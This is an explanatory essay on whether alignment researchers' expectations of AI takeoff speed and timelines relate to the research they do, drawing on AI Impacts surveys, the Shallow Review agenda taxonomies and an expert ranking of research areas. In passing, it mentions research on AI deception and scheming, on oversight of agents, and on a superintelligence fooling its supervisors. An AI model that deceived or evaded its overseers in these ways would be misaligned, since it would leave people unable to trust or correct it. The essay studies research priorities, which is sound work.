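# What surveys show about alignment researchers' takeoff expectations and their research agendas

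## Why takeoff expectations might shape alignment research, and what a survey would have to ask

Alignment research is the part of AI safety work that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Alignment researchers disagree about how fast AI will improve once it nears human ability, and about which research is worth doing. These disagreements may well be linked, since someone who expects a sudden leap past human ability seems to have reason to choose different work from someone who expects decades of gradual improvement. Surveys and interviews are the obvious way to find out whether researchers divide like this.

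A person's research agenda is the alignment work they actually do, which may differ from the work they think well of. Researchers with empirical agendas run experiments on existing models, either through evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, or through interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside it. Theory work looks for general results or guarantees before the systems in question exist. A standard example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and decide. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), notes that some approaches could offer more robust theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, while others are ad hoc and empirical and come sooner, "with rough edges".

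### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is the date by which a person expects AI to reach a stated level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each survey defines it differently. Takeoff speed, by contrast, is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

Suppose two researchers both expect AGI in 2033. One expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, six months later, and the other expects it ten years later. Their expected takeoffs differ by a factor of twenty, but they would give the same answer to a questionnaire that covered only the year of AGI. Forecasters distinguish timelines from takeoff for the same reason. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, forecasts when milestones such as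 the full automation of coding will arrive, and also forecasts takeoff.

A survey would also have to state when takeoff starts and ends. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured it from the first near-human-level AI to one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. On this measure, a fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow one lasts years or decades. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts earlier. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Someone who thinks that period will last eight years, and that superintelligence will follow three months later, expects a slow takeoff by Open Philanthropy's measure and a fast one by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

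Much of the disagreement about speed is about the intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an acceleration in which years of advances happen in months or less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces the idea to I.J. Good in 1966 and defines it by its mechanism: AI builds better AI until the process no longer needs people.

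In the usual model of that mechanism, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Here λ is how much extra research effort adds, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and less certain estimates above 1 for other kinds of software. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But there may well be other bottlenecks, such as the computing power that experiments need, and the evidence on those is mixed,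 so well-informed people can disagree.

People disagree about whether earlier AGI would make takeoff faster or slower, so a timeline can't serve as even a rough stand-in for takeoff speed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on planning under different timelines, pairs later AGI with slower takeoff. It argues that if each increment of intelligence is hard to get, AGI comes later and progress after it is slower too. It adds that software improvement, the quickest feedback loop, is probably the one that AI takes over earliest. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement of OpenAI's strategy by its chief executive, argues that early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely, because there will be less spare computing hardware for the new systems to expand into.

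### From expectations to agendas

If AI passes from human level to far beyond it within months, researchers get few chances to learn from a failed method and try again, so their methods have to work more or less the first time. That favours work done in advance, particularly theory, because experiments on today's models may reveal little about systems that differ greatly from them. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments must prepare before an explosion begins, because it may be too late to act once it has. Takeoff speed also affects who does the research, according to Shlegeris (2022). *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that people already motivated by existential risk play a larger part in alignment research if takeoff is fast, whereas in a slow takeoff the problems show up in weaker systems and industry works on many of them.

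In a slow takeoff, researchers can test a method on one generation of models, find out where it fails, and fix it before the next generation arrives. Altman wrote that a slower takeoff gives more time to work out safety empirically, and OpenAI gave a related reason for releasing less powerful systems early, saying it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The Decoder, a news site, later reported that OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough and had taken a more practical approach to safety as a result. This is one organisation's account of itself, but it is an example of takeoff expectations shaping safety methods.

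These two arguments address opposite ends of the same scale, and both predict that researchers who expect a faster takeoff are more likely to do theory. In a survey, this would appear as a positive correlation between expected speed and theory work (a correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two answers rise and fall together). If the survey records takeoff in years, the correlation would be negative, because more years means a slower takeoff.

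There are at least three ways for the prediction to fail without anybody being inconsistent.

A takeoff can be gradual in calendar time or relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. Shah and colleagues take seriously the possibility that automated research will leave very little calendar time to react. They still favour iterative, empirical testing because they assume that a modest increase in inputs won't produce a large jump in general capabilities. If AI systems also do much of the safety research, a year's worth of checking might fit into a few weeks. I think the main question is whether AI labour can make up for the lost time in this way. A researcher who believes it can may expect a fast takeoff and still choose experimental work, and a survey question about months and years would not capture the belief behind that choice.

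Researchers may also have reason to prepare for a takeoff they consider unlikely, if their work would do more good there. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought slow takeoffs more desirable, partly because researchers would see the threat clearly and society might put in perhaps hundreds of times more work. They therefore concluded that safety research today should generally target fast takeoffs, where so little other work will get done that each extra piece of work matters more. For example, a researcher might give fast takeoff a 20% chance but think a year of work does five times as much good there. The relative expected benefit is then 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for work on fast takeoff and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work on slow takeoff, so this researcher would prepare for the fast one.

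Repeated testing only helps with failures that people can see. If developers train each model until its visible faults disappear, hidden faults may remain after any number of rounds. A slow takeoff would then be a weaker reason to prefer experiments than it seems.

The remaining argument is that if AGI may be only a few years off, work that produces useful results soon looks better than work that needs decades. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want "anytime" measures, which developers can add quickly to current training methods, and leave more foundational exploration out of scope. Forethought likewise thinks that plans built on ready-to-use techniques are most valuable on short timelines. If this argument describes how researchers choose their work, those with shorter timelines should be more likely to do empirical work.

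Nesov (2025) disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that even a hopelessly incomplete theory can direct the AI researchers who may later take it up. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to pursue. A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably still make such research ten times less useful, and that it takes time away from work on existing models or policy. Another, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that someone has to set the AI agents to work on the theory, which is unlikely if AI company leaders don't respect it. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* reaches a conclusion close to Nesov's, arguing that a researcher who expects catastrophe soon and thinks no near-term approach can reduce the risk loses nothing by working on longer projects.

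Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence before the end of that year has a reason to do theory in advance, because takeoff would be fast, but also a reason to skip theory that nobody will finish, because the timeline is short. This person could adopt either of two opposite agendas, Shah and colleagues' (experiments now, with AI help later) or Nesov's (theory now, for AI to complete later).

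These two effects can cancel in a survey, so the same influences on people's choices can produce a strong correlation or none, depending on how the two beliefs are related. Suppose, using invented numbers, that expecting a fast takeoff moves people towards theory with a strength of 0.3 and expecting AGI soon moves them away from it with a strength of 0.5, each measured in standard deviations with the other belief held fixed. If the two beliefs correlate at +0.6, as they might if Forethought is right, the plain correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and doing theory work is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. If they correlate at −0.6, as Altman's reasoning might suggest, it is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

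### What a direct test needs

A direct test needs a question about takeoff that states a starting point and an end point. For the reasons above, a question about the date of AGI can't replace it, but it is also worth asking so that an analyst can separate the influence of takeoff expectations from that of expected AGI dates.

The survey also needs to ask about respondents' own research agendas. Asking how promising they find interpretability or agent foundations yields an approach rating, a judgement about a line of research they may never have worked on. Someone may find theory promising but work on something else because they lack the training for it or because another job was open.

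Finally, both answers have to come from the same people, drawn from a defined population. Group averages aren't enough, because the staff of one laboratory could expect faster takeoff and run more experiments than the staff of another even if, within each laboratory, the people who expect the fastest takeoff are the ones doing theory. The population has to be defined so that readers can tell whom the answers represent. Field and colleagues found researchers through literature searches, conference workshops and personal networks, invited 182 and interviewed 25. This is a reasonable way to collect the reasons people give, but it can't show how common a combination of views is among alignment researchers.

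Even a clear correlation between takeoff expectations and research agendas would not show which influences the other. In a reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël suspects that researchers already invested in theory look for reasons why it should stay relevant. Their takeoff forecasts could be biased in the same way.

None of the main surveys of alignment researchers and AI safety staff reports how a respondent's expected takeoff speed relates to their own research agenda. Most instead measure timelines, ratings of approaches, priorities for resources, or the organisation a respondent works for.

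## How surveys ask about takeoff and timelines

Surveys of AI safety leaders use the most familiar question about AI expectations: by what year does the respondent think there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist? The answer gives the median of a person's forecast but not its spread. Two people can both answer 2040 even if one gives AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and the other gives it almost no chance before 2036. A 25% chance that early is a good reason to hurry. The question also doesn't cover takeoff.

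A 2024 questionnaire of alignment researchers instead asked how far they agreed that AGI would arrive within five years. This question takes seconds to answer, and it separates people who expect AGI very soon from everyone else. It doesn't reveal differences among the rest, because someone who expects AGI in 2032 and someone who expects it in 2090 may both disagree. Mild agreement is also hard to interpret, since it might mean a 60% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Like the 50% year, the question leaves out what happens after AGI.

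A survey can also describe a whole catastrophe scenario and ask how likely it is. One survey of staff at AI safety organisations included a "Superintelligence" scenario that assumed fast takeoff. Answers to such a question depend on the rest of the scenario as well as on takeoff speed. Suppose one respondent gives fast takeoff an 80% chance of happening and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, while another puts these chances at 10% and 80%. Both should answer 8%, despite their very different views on takeoff.

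Researchers could also estimate how long a person expects takeoff to last by asking when they expect AGI and superintelligence, then calculating the years between the two dates. In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, respondents gave separate dates for AGI, superintelligence and self-improving AI. But Cybernews offered ranges of years, so the answers don't give a precise takeoff length. Someone who chose three to five years for AGI and six to ten for superintelligence could expect a takeoff of anywhere from one to seven years.

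The remaining method is to ask people how likely rapid progress is within a set time, assuming that human-level AI exists. This measures takeoff separately from the timeline, and its survey answers go back the furthest.

### The three intelligence explosion questions

Those answers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts invited authors who had recently published at leading machine learning venues, whatever their subject, so the respondents are AI researchers in general rather than alignment researchers specifically. Some presumably work on alignment, but the answers are mainly useful here as evidence of how people respond to such questions.

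The wording has stayed almost the same, so the rounds are comparable. But according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI.

AI Impacts uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for human-level AI. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

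AI Impacts then asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways.

- The argument question presents a short piece of reasoning. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents choose one of five probability bands for how likely they find the argument to be "broadly correct".
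- The speed-up question has respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then give the probability that global technological progress will become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and within thirty.
- The superhuman AI question uses the same two periods. It asks for the probability of AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the median answers for the first three rounds, with the number of respondents in brackets.

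| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

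In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that vastly superhuman AI would exist within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance that it would exist within thirty years. A single person who gave both answers would put a 10% chance on a takeoff of under two years, about 50% on one lasting between two and thirty years, and 40% on a longer takeoff or none at all. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's measure, a fast takeoff lasts months at most, so the typical AI researcher doesn't expect one.

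However, the two periods are far apart. Answers of 10% and 60% could come from someone who thinks superhuman AI becomes more likely than not after three years, or after twenty-nine. An alignment researcher who believed the first would expect to have time for perhaps one or two rounds of testing, while one who believed the second would expect to have most of a career. The two-year cut-off also groups a takeoff of one week with one of twenty months.

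The argument question asks respondents to judge an argument that the feedback loop *could* cause an intelligence explosion if AI did nearly all the research. The median answer is about even, which seems to show more belief in an explosion, but someone may accept the argument and still expect a shortage of computing power to prevent one. In a figure caption, Grace, Stewart and colleagues treat the answers as the chance that progress becomes ten times faster within five years of HLMI, which is a stronger claim than the one respondents read. They are more careful in their overall conclusion that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence.

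They also describe the results as remarkably stable since 2016. The median answer to the argument question has been stable partly because the answer bands are wide, and it has been close to the edge of its band throughout. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 9% found the argument quite likely to be correct, 20% likely, 24% about even, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. The two sceptical bands held 47% of the answers, so a shift of a few points would have moved the median to "unlikely". In 2016 they held 50%, according to the rounded figures in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round.

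For a study of research agendas, the spread of these answers matters more than their median, because a belief that everyone shares can't correlate with anything. AI researchers are about as divided on this question as a five-point scale allows. If alignment researchers are similarly divided, their beliefs vary enough to test whether they correlate with research agendas.

It is unclear whether the three questions measure a single underlying belief. The 2023 data can't be used to check, because each participant who reached this part of the survey answered only one of them. The 2016 data might be usable, since the three questions drew at least 671 answers from 352 respondents, so some people must have answered more than one. If those who accepted the argument also gave high probabilities of superhuman AI within two years, a later survey could ask just one of the questions with some confidence.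 If they didn't, a correlation between "takeoff expectations" and research agenda would depend on which question the survey used.

### Where the clock starts

The best-known complaint about the wording is that the definition of HLMI sets a very high bar. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *AI Impacts Survey*, because the definition covers every task, including physical work, and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. He is discussing the forecast dates, but the definition also affects two of the three takeoff questions, which measure time from HLMI.

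The same belief about takeoff could count as very fast on one survey question and very slow on another. For example, a researcher might expect AI to automate AI research well before robots can wire a house, so that the intelligence explosion happens before HLMI. This researcher might put the chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI close to 100%, because it would already exist in everything but manual work. But they might put the chance that technological progress becomes dramatically faster in those two years close to zero, because the acceleration would already have happened.

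Judging by their combined forecasts, few of the 2023 respondents clearly had in mind an intelligence explosion that comes before human-level AI. They gave AI a 50% chance of wiring a new home within 17 years and of researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper within 19. But people who study takeoff professionally consider that order plausible. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% thought that self-improving AI already existed and only 22.3% thought that AGI did, so at least a few respondents must have put self-improvement first. A survey of alignment researchers would be better if it measured takeoff from the automation of AI research, or let respondents say that the explosion comes before human-level AI.

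Grace responds to general criticism of the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published before the results of the fourth round. She writes that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust and credible the methodology is. She accepts that AI Impacts may be partly to blame for not describing it fully enough, and calls its post on the 2022 survey terse.

A better method doesn't make HLMI a less demanding threshold. Grace and her colleagues addressed worries about wording more directly by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents and measuring how much the answers changed.

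### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

Forecasts shifted most when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast HLMI, which concerns every task, and 774 forecast the full automation of labour, which is defined in nearly the same way but concerns every occupation. Labour is fully automatable when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

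This was true in more than one year. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives both dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives them for the fourth.

| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
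| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation were first asked when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then asked to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult examples may have led them to forecast later dates. The 2024 preprint also suggests that respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may take "automation" to mean that employers actually use the machines. If so, respondents were partly forecasting two different events, and only part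 of the gap is a framing effect (a change in answers caused by wording alone).

The same survey has a cleaner example, in which all respondents were asked about HLMI. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. The 50% date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed periods.

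A third method estimates the date indirectly. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the direct forecast for HLMI (24 years) and far from the one for full automation (93 years). This is some reason to trust the earlier dates more, although each projection covers only one area of AI and assumes that progress won't accelerate.

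The published dates also depend on analysts' choices. Each respondent supplies only three points, so analysts have to fit a curve to them and then combine hundreds of curves into one. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions and averaged them. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) identifies these as the two key steps and points out that both involve judgement. A study of research agendas needs each person's forecast rather than the group's, so it could skip the combining step, but it would still have to fit the curves or use the raw answers.

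### What wording does to a correlation

A 69-year gap between answers to different versions of the question could undermine any comparison between researchers' expectations and their agendas, depending on who answered which version.

If every respondent answers the same version of the question, and that version adds 69 years to everyone's date, the correlation between dates and research agenda doesn't change, because the same people would still give the earliest dates.

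Pooling answers to both versions can weaken the measured correlation between respondents' timelines and their research. In an invented example, half the respondents answer each version, the dates within each version have a standard deviation of 20 years, and the true correlation between expecting a later date and doing theory work is 0.4. The variance of the pooled dates is the variance within each version plus the square of half the 69-year gap between versions, or 20² + 34.5² ≈ 1,590. The pooled standard deviation is therefore about 40 years, and the difference in wording halves the measured correlation to 0.2. Pooling two versions that are only 17 years apart, like the fixed probabilities and the fixed periods, would reduce the original correlation to about 0.37.

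An analyst who knows which version each person saw can correct for this by calculating the correlation within each version and then averaging the results. This works because the versions were assigned at random.

Comparing separate surveys is riskier because they differ in both wording and respondents. Suppose one survey asks theorists about occupations, another asks empirical researchers about tasks, and the two groups hold exactly the same beliefs. With groups of equal size and the same invented spread, combining the surveys would give a correlation of 34.5/40, or about 0.87, between doing theory and expecting a later date, entirely because of the wording. No later analysis could remove this correlation, because neither group answered the other's question.

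Theorists and empirical researchers might also react differently to the wording. Suppose theorists treat tasks and occupations as the same thing and answer 2045 to both, while empirical researchers answer 2040 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. Theorists then expect automation five years later than empirical researchers when asked about tasks, but 65 years earlier when asked about occupations, so the correlation between research agenda and timelines changes sign. Randomly assigning the wording would reveal this, while a survey with a single version would show only the sign its wording produced.

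All of these effects concern dates. The three intelligence explosion questions are about different things, so they can't show how much wording alone would shift an expected takeoff speed. Takeoff probably isn't easier to estimate than dates, since most people have less practice thinking about the years after human-level AI than the years before it, and the same survey design yields a median of 10% or "about even" depending on which aspect of an explosion the question is about.

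### How quickly answers go out of date

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Neither its announcement nor Portfolio's account includes any answers to the three intelligence explosion questions, so the comparison of takeoff expectations across years stops at 2023. Portfolio does report a further move towards earlier dates.

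Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) suggests that a takeoff forecast from 2023 or 2024 may no longer match the views of the person who gave it. The article, published in November 2026, described a sharp change of mood within a few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, now expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Much of the alarm followed a METR report of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. The article can't substitute for a survey, because it quotes some of the most alarmed people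 in the field, and it reports that the consensus even among them puts the extreme risks a few years away.

If everyone's forecast shifted by the same amount, the correlation between forecasts and agendas would still hold, but news of this kind probably moves some people more than others. Researchers who work with the newest models every day may update first, and they are disproportionately empirical researchers. For a month or two, they would appear to expect a faster takeoff than theorists do, only because the evidence had reached them sooner. A survey that was open when the news broke would also mix forecasts from before and after it, so surveys should close quickly or record the date of each answer.

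## How surveys record what researchers work on or favour

A survey of takeoff expectations also has to record what its respondents do. Its questions can cover what they work on, how promising they find each approach, where they would put extra money or staff, or who employs them. These questions aren't interchangeable, because each of one person's answers can suggest a different research agenda.

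Asking people what they work on comes closest to what a direct test needs, but it can mislead if the form allows only one answer. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), an index of all the current AI safety agendas its compilers could find, lists the researcher Owain Evans under both capability evaluations and deception detection. These are in different top-level groups, so a form that allowed only one answer would leave one out.

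Researchers' ratings of different approaches are a misleading guide to what they work on when their skills don't match their opinions. Suppose a theorist considers interpretability the most promising work in the field but is a poor programmer. An analyst who saw only her ratings would count her as a supporter of empirical work. If she also expected a fast takeoff, she would seem to contradict the prediction that people who expect one do theory, even though she does theory herself.

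Some surveys of AI safety leaders include questions about where extra money or staff should go, and the answers depend on what other people already fund. The 2023 review suggests, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, "probably has its share of people by now". It gives a rough guess of 80 full-time staff for the most ambitious version. A researcher could agree with the review and want the next grant to go to theory, but keep working on interpretability because they think it's the most valuable work there is.

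An employer is the easiest of the four to record, since an analyst can often look it up. For a small organisation such as Timaeus, which had about ten people studying how structure develops inside models during training, knowing the employer also largely identifies the agenda. This isn't true of Anthropic or Google DeepMind's alignment team, which *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* puts in a separate group for "labs with miscellaneous efforts" because they pursue many approaches instead of one agenda. Two people on the same team could therefore have different agendas and opposite views of takeoff.

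### Sorting agendas into groups

Survey designers combine agendas into groups because few respondents would pick any one agenda if each were listed separately. When AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, it asked them to rate approaches using groups taken from the 2023 review. It cautions in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that the ratings only apply within that framework.

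The 2023 review has four main groups:

- "Understand existing models" covers evaluations, interpretability and research on how models learn.
- "Control the thing" covers ways of changing or restricting a model's behaviour, from fine-tuning to edits of its internal workings.
- "Make AI solve it" covers the use of AI to supervise other AI or to help with alignment research.
- "Theory" covers agent foundations, proposals for provably safe systems, and corrigibility (how to keep a very capable system open to correction), among other things.

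The review included any agenda that the lead compiler had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. One entry therefore covers a single researcher, while another covers roughly a thousand people working on prosaic alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. The compilers warned that readers would probably dislike the grouping and that the review probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

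The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), came out in December 2024. The third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to the end of November 2025. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as in 2024. They group work into a single agenda based on similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and they let the same work appear in several places.

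The groups also changed between the 2023 and 2025 editions. Evaluations and interpretability shared a group in 2023 but have one each in 2025. Provably safe systems came under theory in 2023, while the nearest equivalent in 2025, guaranteed-safe AI, comes under "safety by construction". Someone who worked on provable safety throughout would count as a theorist in 2023 but not in 2025. If that person expected a fast takeoff, this reclassification alone would weaken the correlation between fast-takeoff expectations and theory.

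No neutral grouping is available to replace these. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), written by a postdoctoral researcher, describes its list as probably biased towards the areas the researcher knows best. Borrowed lists can also contain mistakes. Someone from AE Studio commented on the 2025 review that the titles of all three papers or posts it listed for the company appeared to be made up. Survey designers would benefit from asking researchers to check how the questionnaire describes their work.

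### Opposite takeoff assumptions in the same group

Some broad categories combine agendas that seem to suit very different takeoffs. The theory category in the 2023 review includes people working on the "sharp left turn" and others working on hierarchical agency. The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment fails to keep up, which is close to assuming a fast takeoff. Hierarchical agency concerns agents made up of other agents. The research group behind it, Alignment of Complex Systems, also studies large systems of interacting AIs, and contrasts this with the field's usual focus on a single dominant AI. A world of many comparable AIs fits more naturally with a gradual takeoff, because a sudden jump would tend to put one system far ahead. Neither entry gives an expected length of takeoff, so this contrast is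 inferred only from the subject matter.

In an invented example, ten theorists who study the sharp left turn each expect takeoff to last one year, and ten who study hierarchical agency each expect it to last nine. The theorists' average is five years. If empirical researchers also average five, the correlation between doing theory and expected takeoff length is zero, even though a theorist's specific agenda predicts their expectation perfectly.

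The "Make AI solve it" group has a similar mixture. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry on the website of that year's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, is about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Researchers find a technique that works, then track whether it fails as capabilities increase. This requires capabilities to rise slowly enough for people to see the failure and respond. The group also includes an agenda on supervising AIs that improve other AIs, with benchmarks for self-modification. That agenda directly addresses the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

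Interpretability includes work suited to different timelines. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes using lightweight tools to develop monitoring methods quickly instead of fully reverse-engineering the model. Someone who expects AGI in three years has an obvious reason to prefer the quicker approach, but a questionnaire with a single option for interpretability would group them with researchers pursuing full reverse-engineering.

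The reviews seem to offer a way to infer researchers' takeoff expectations from their agendas, without asking about takeoff directly, because they list assumptions behind some agendas. In 2023, the compilers listed "things are generally smooth" among the assumptions behind prosaic alignment. They also wrote that scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI on tasks that are hard to check directly, depends on there being no huge spikes in capability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) repeats the smoothness assumption for a technique that prompts mild misbehaviour during training to prevent worse misbehaviour later.

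But the compilers called the 2023 assumptions "imputed", and they hadn't seen the organisations state the accompanying reasoning. If an analyst used these labels as data, everyone in prosaic alignment would be counted as expecting a smooth takeoff by definition, and the resulting correlation would only describe the compilers' opinions. "Smooth" is also ambiguous, since progress that is smooth relative to computing power can still be very fast in calendar time.

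The 2025 review has a finer set of labels, which link agendas to the alignment problems they might help solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists thirteen problems. The compilers matched 29 agendas to the problem of goals that generalise badly to new situations, and 26 to the risk that a superintelligence fools its human supervisors. None of the thirteen is about takeoff speed, so these labels can't sort agendas by it either.

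### A ranking of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most detailed survey of research priorities. It divides technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. The researchers started from existing literature reviews, particularly one on the safety of large language models, and revised the list after consulting about fifteen experts. The list covers more than alignment, with categories for fairness, privacy and hardware security as well as for interpretability and scalable oversight.

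The survey team invited the first authors and some co-authors of publications that exemplified each area, along with other specialists found through literature searches and recommendations. They contacted 470 people on 21 December 2024. In February 2025, they contacted another 45 to get more answers in categories that had few. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 had rated at least one area, a response rate of about 10%.

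Of these, 43 also answered questions about their background. About half were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits, and one worked mainly for a government. Some 84% listed their expertise as machine learning, AI, computer science or engineering, and 7% listed public policy or governance. The most common level of experience was five to ten years.

Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them on two five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For importance, they judged whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they judged whether about $10 million of extra investment over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. They could answer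 "don't know" or skip an area.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale, including every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. These are the highest- and lowest-scoring of the remaining 76 areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

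| Rank | Research area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluations for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
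| 5 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 72 | Uses of control theory in AI safety | 8.04 | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) |
| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | 8.00 | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterization | 6.67 | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 6.22 | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) |
| 76 | Analysis of optimization and loss landscapes | 4.67 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

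The top area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models get larger, and the next four involve testing or monitoring models. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theoretical work.

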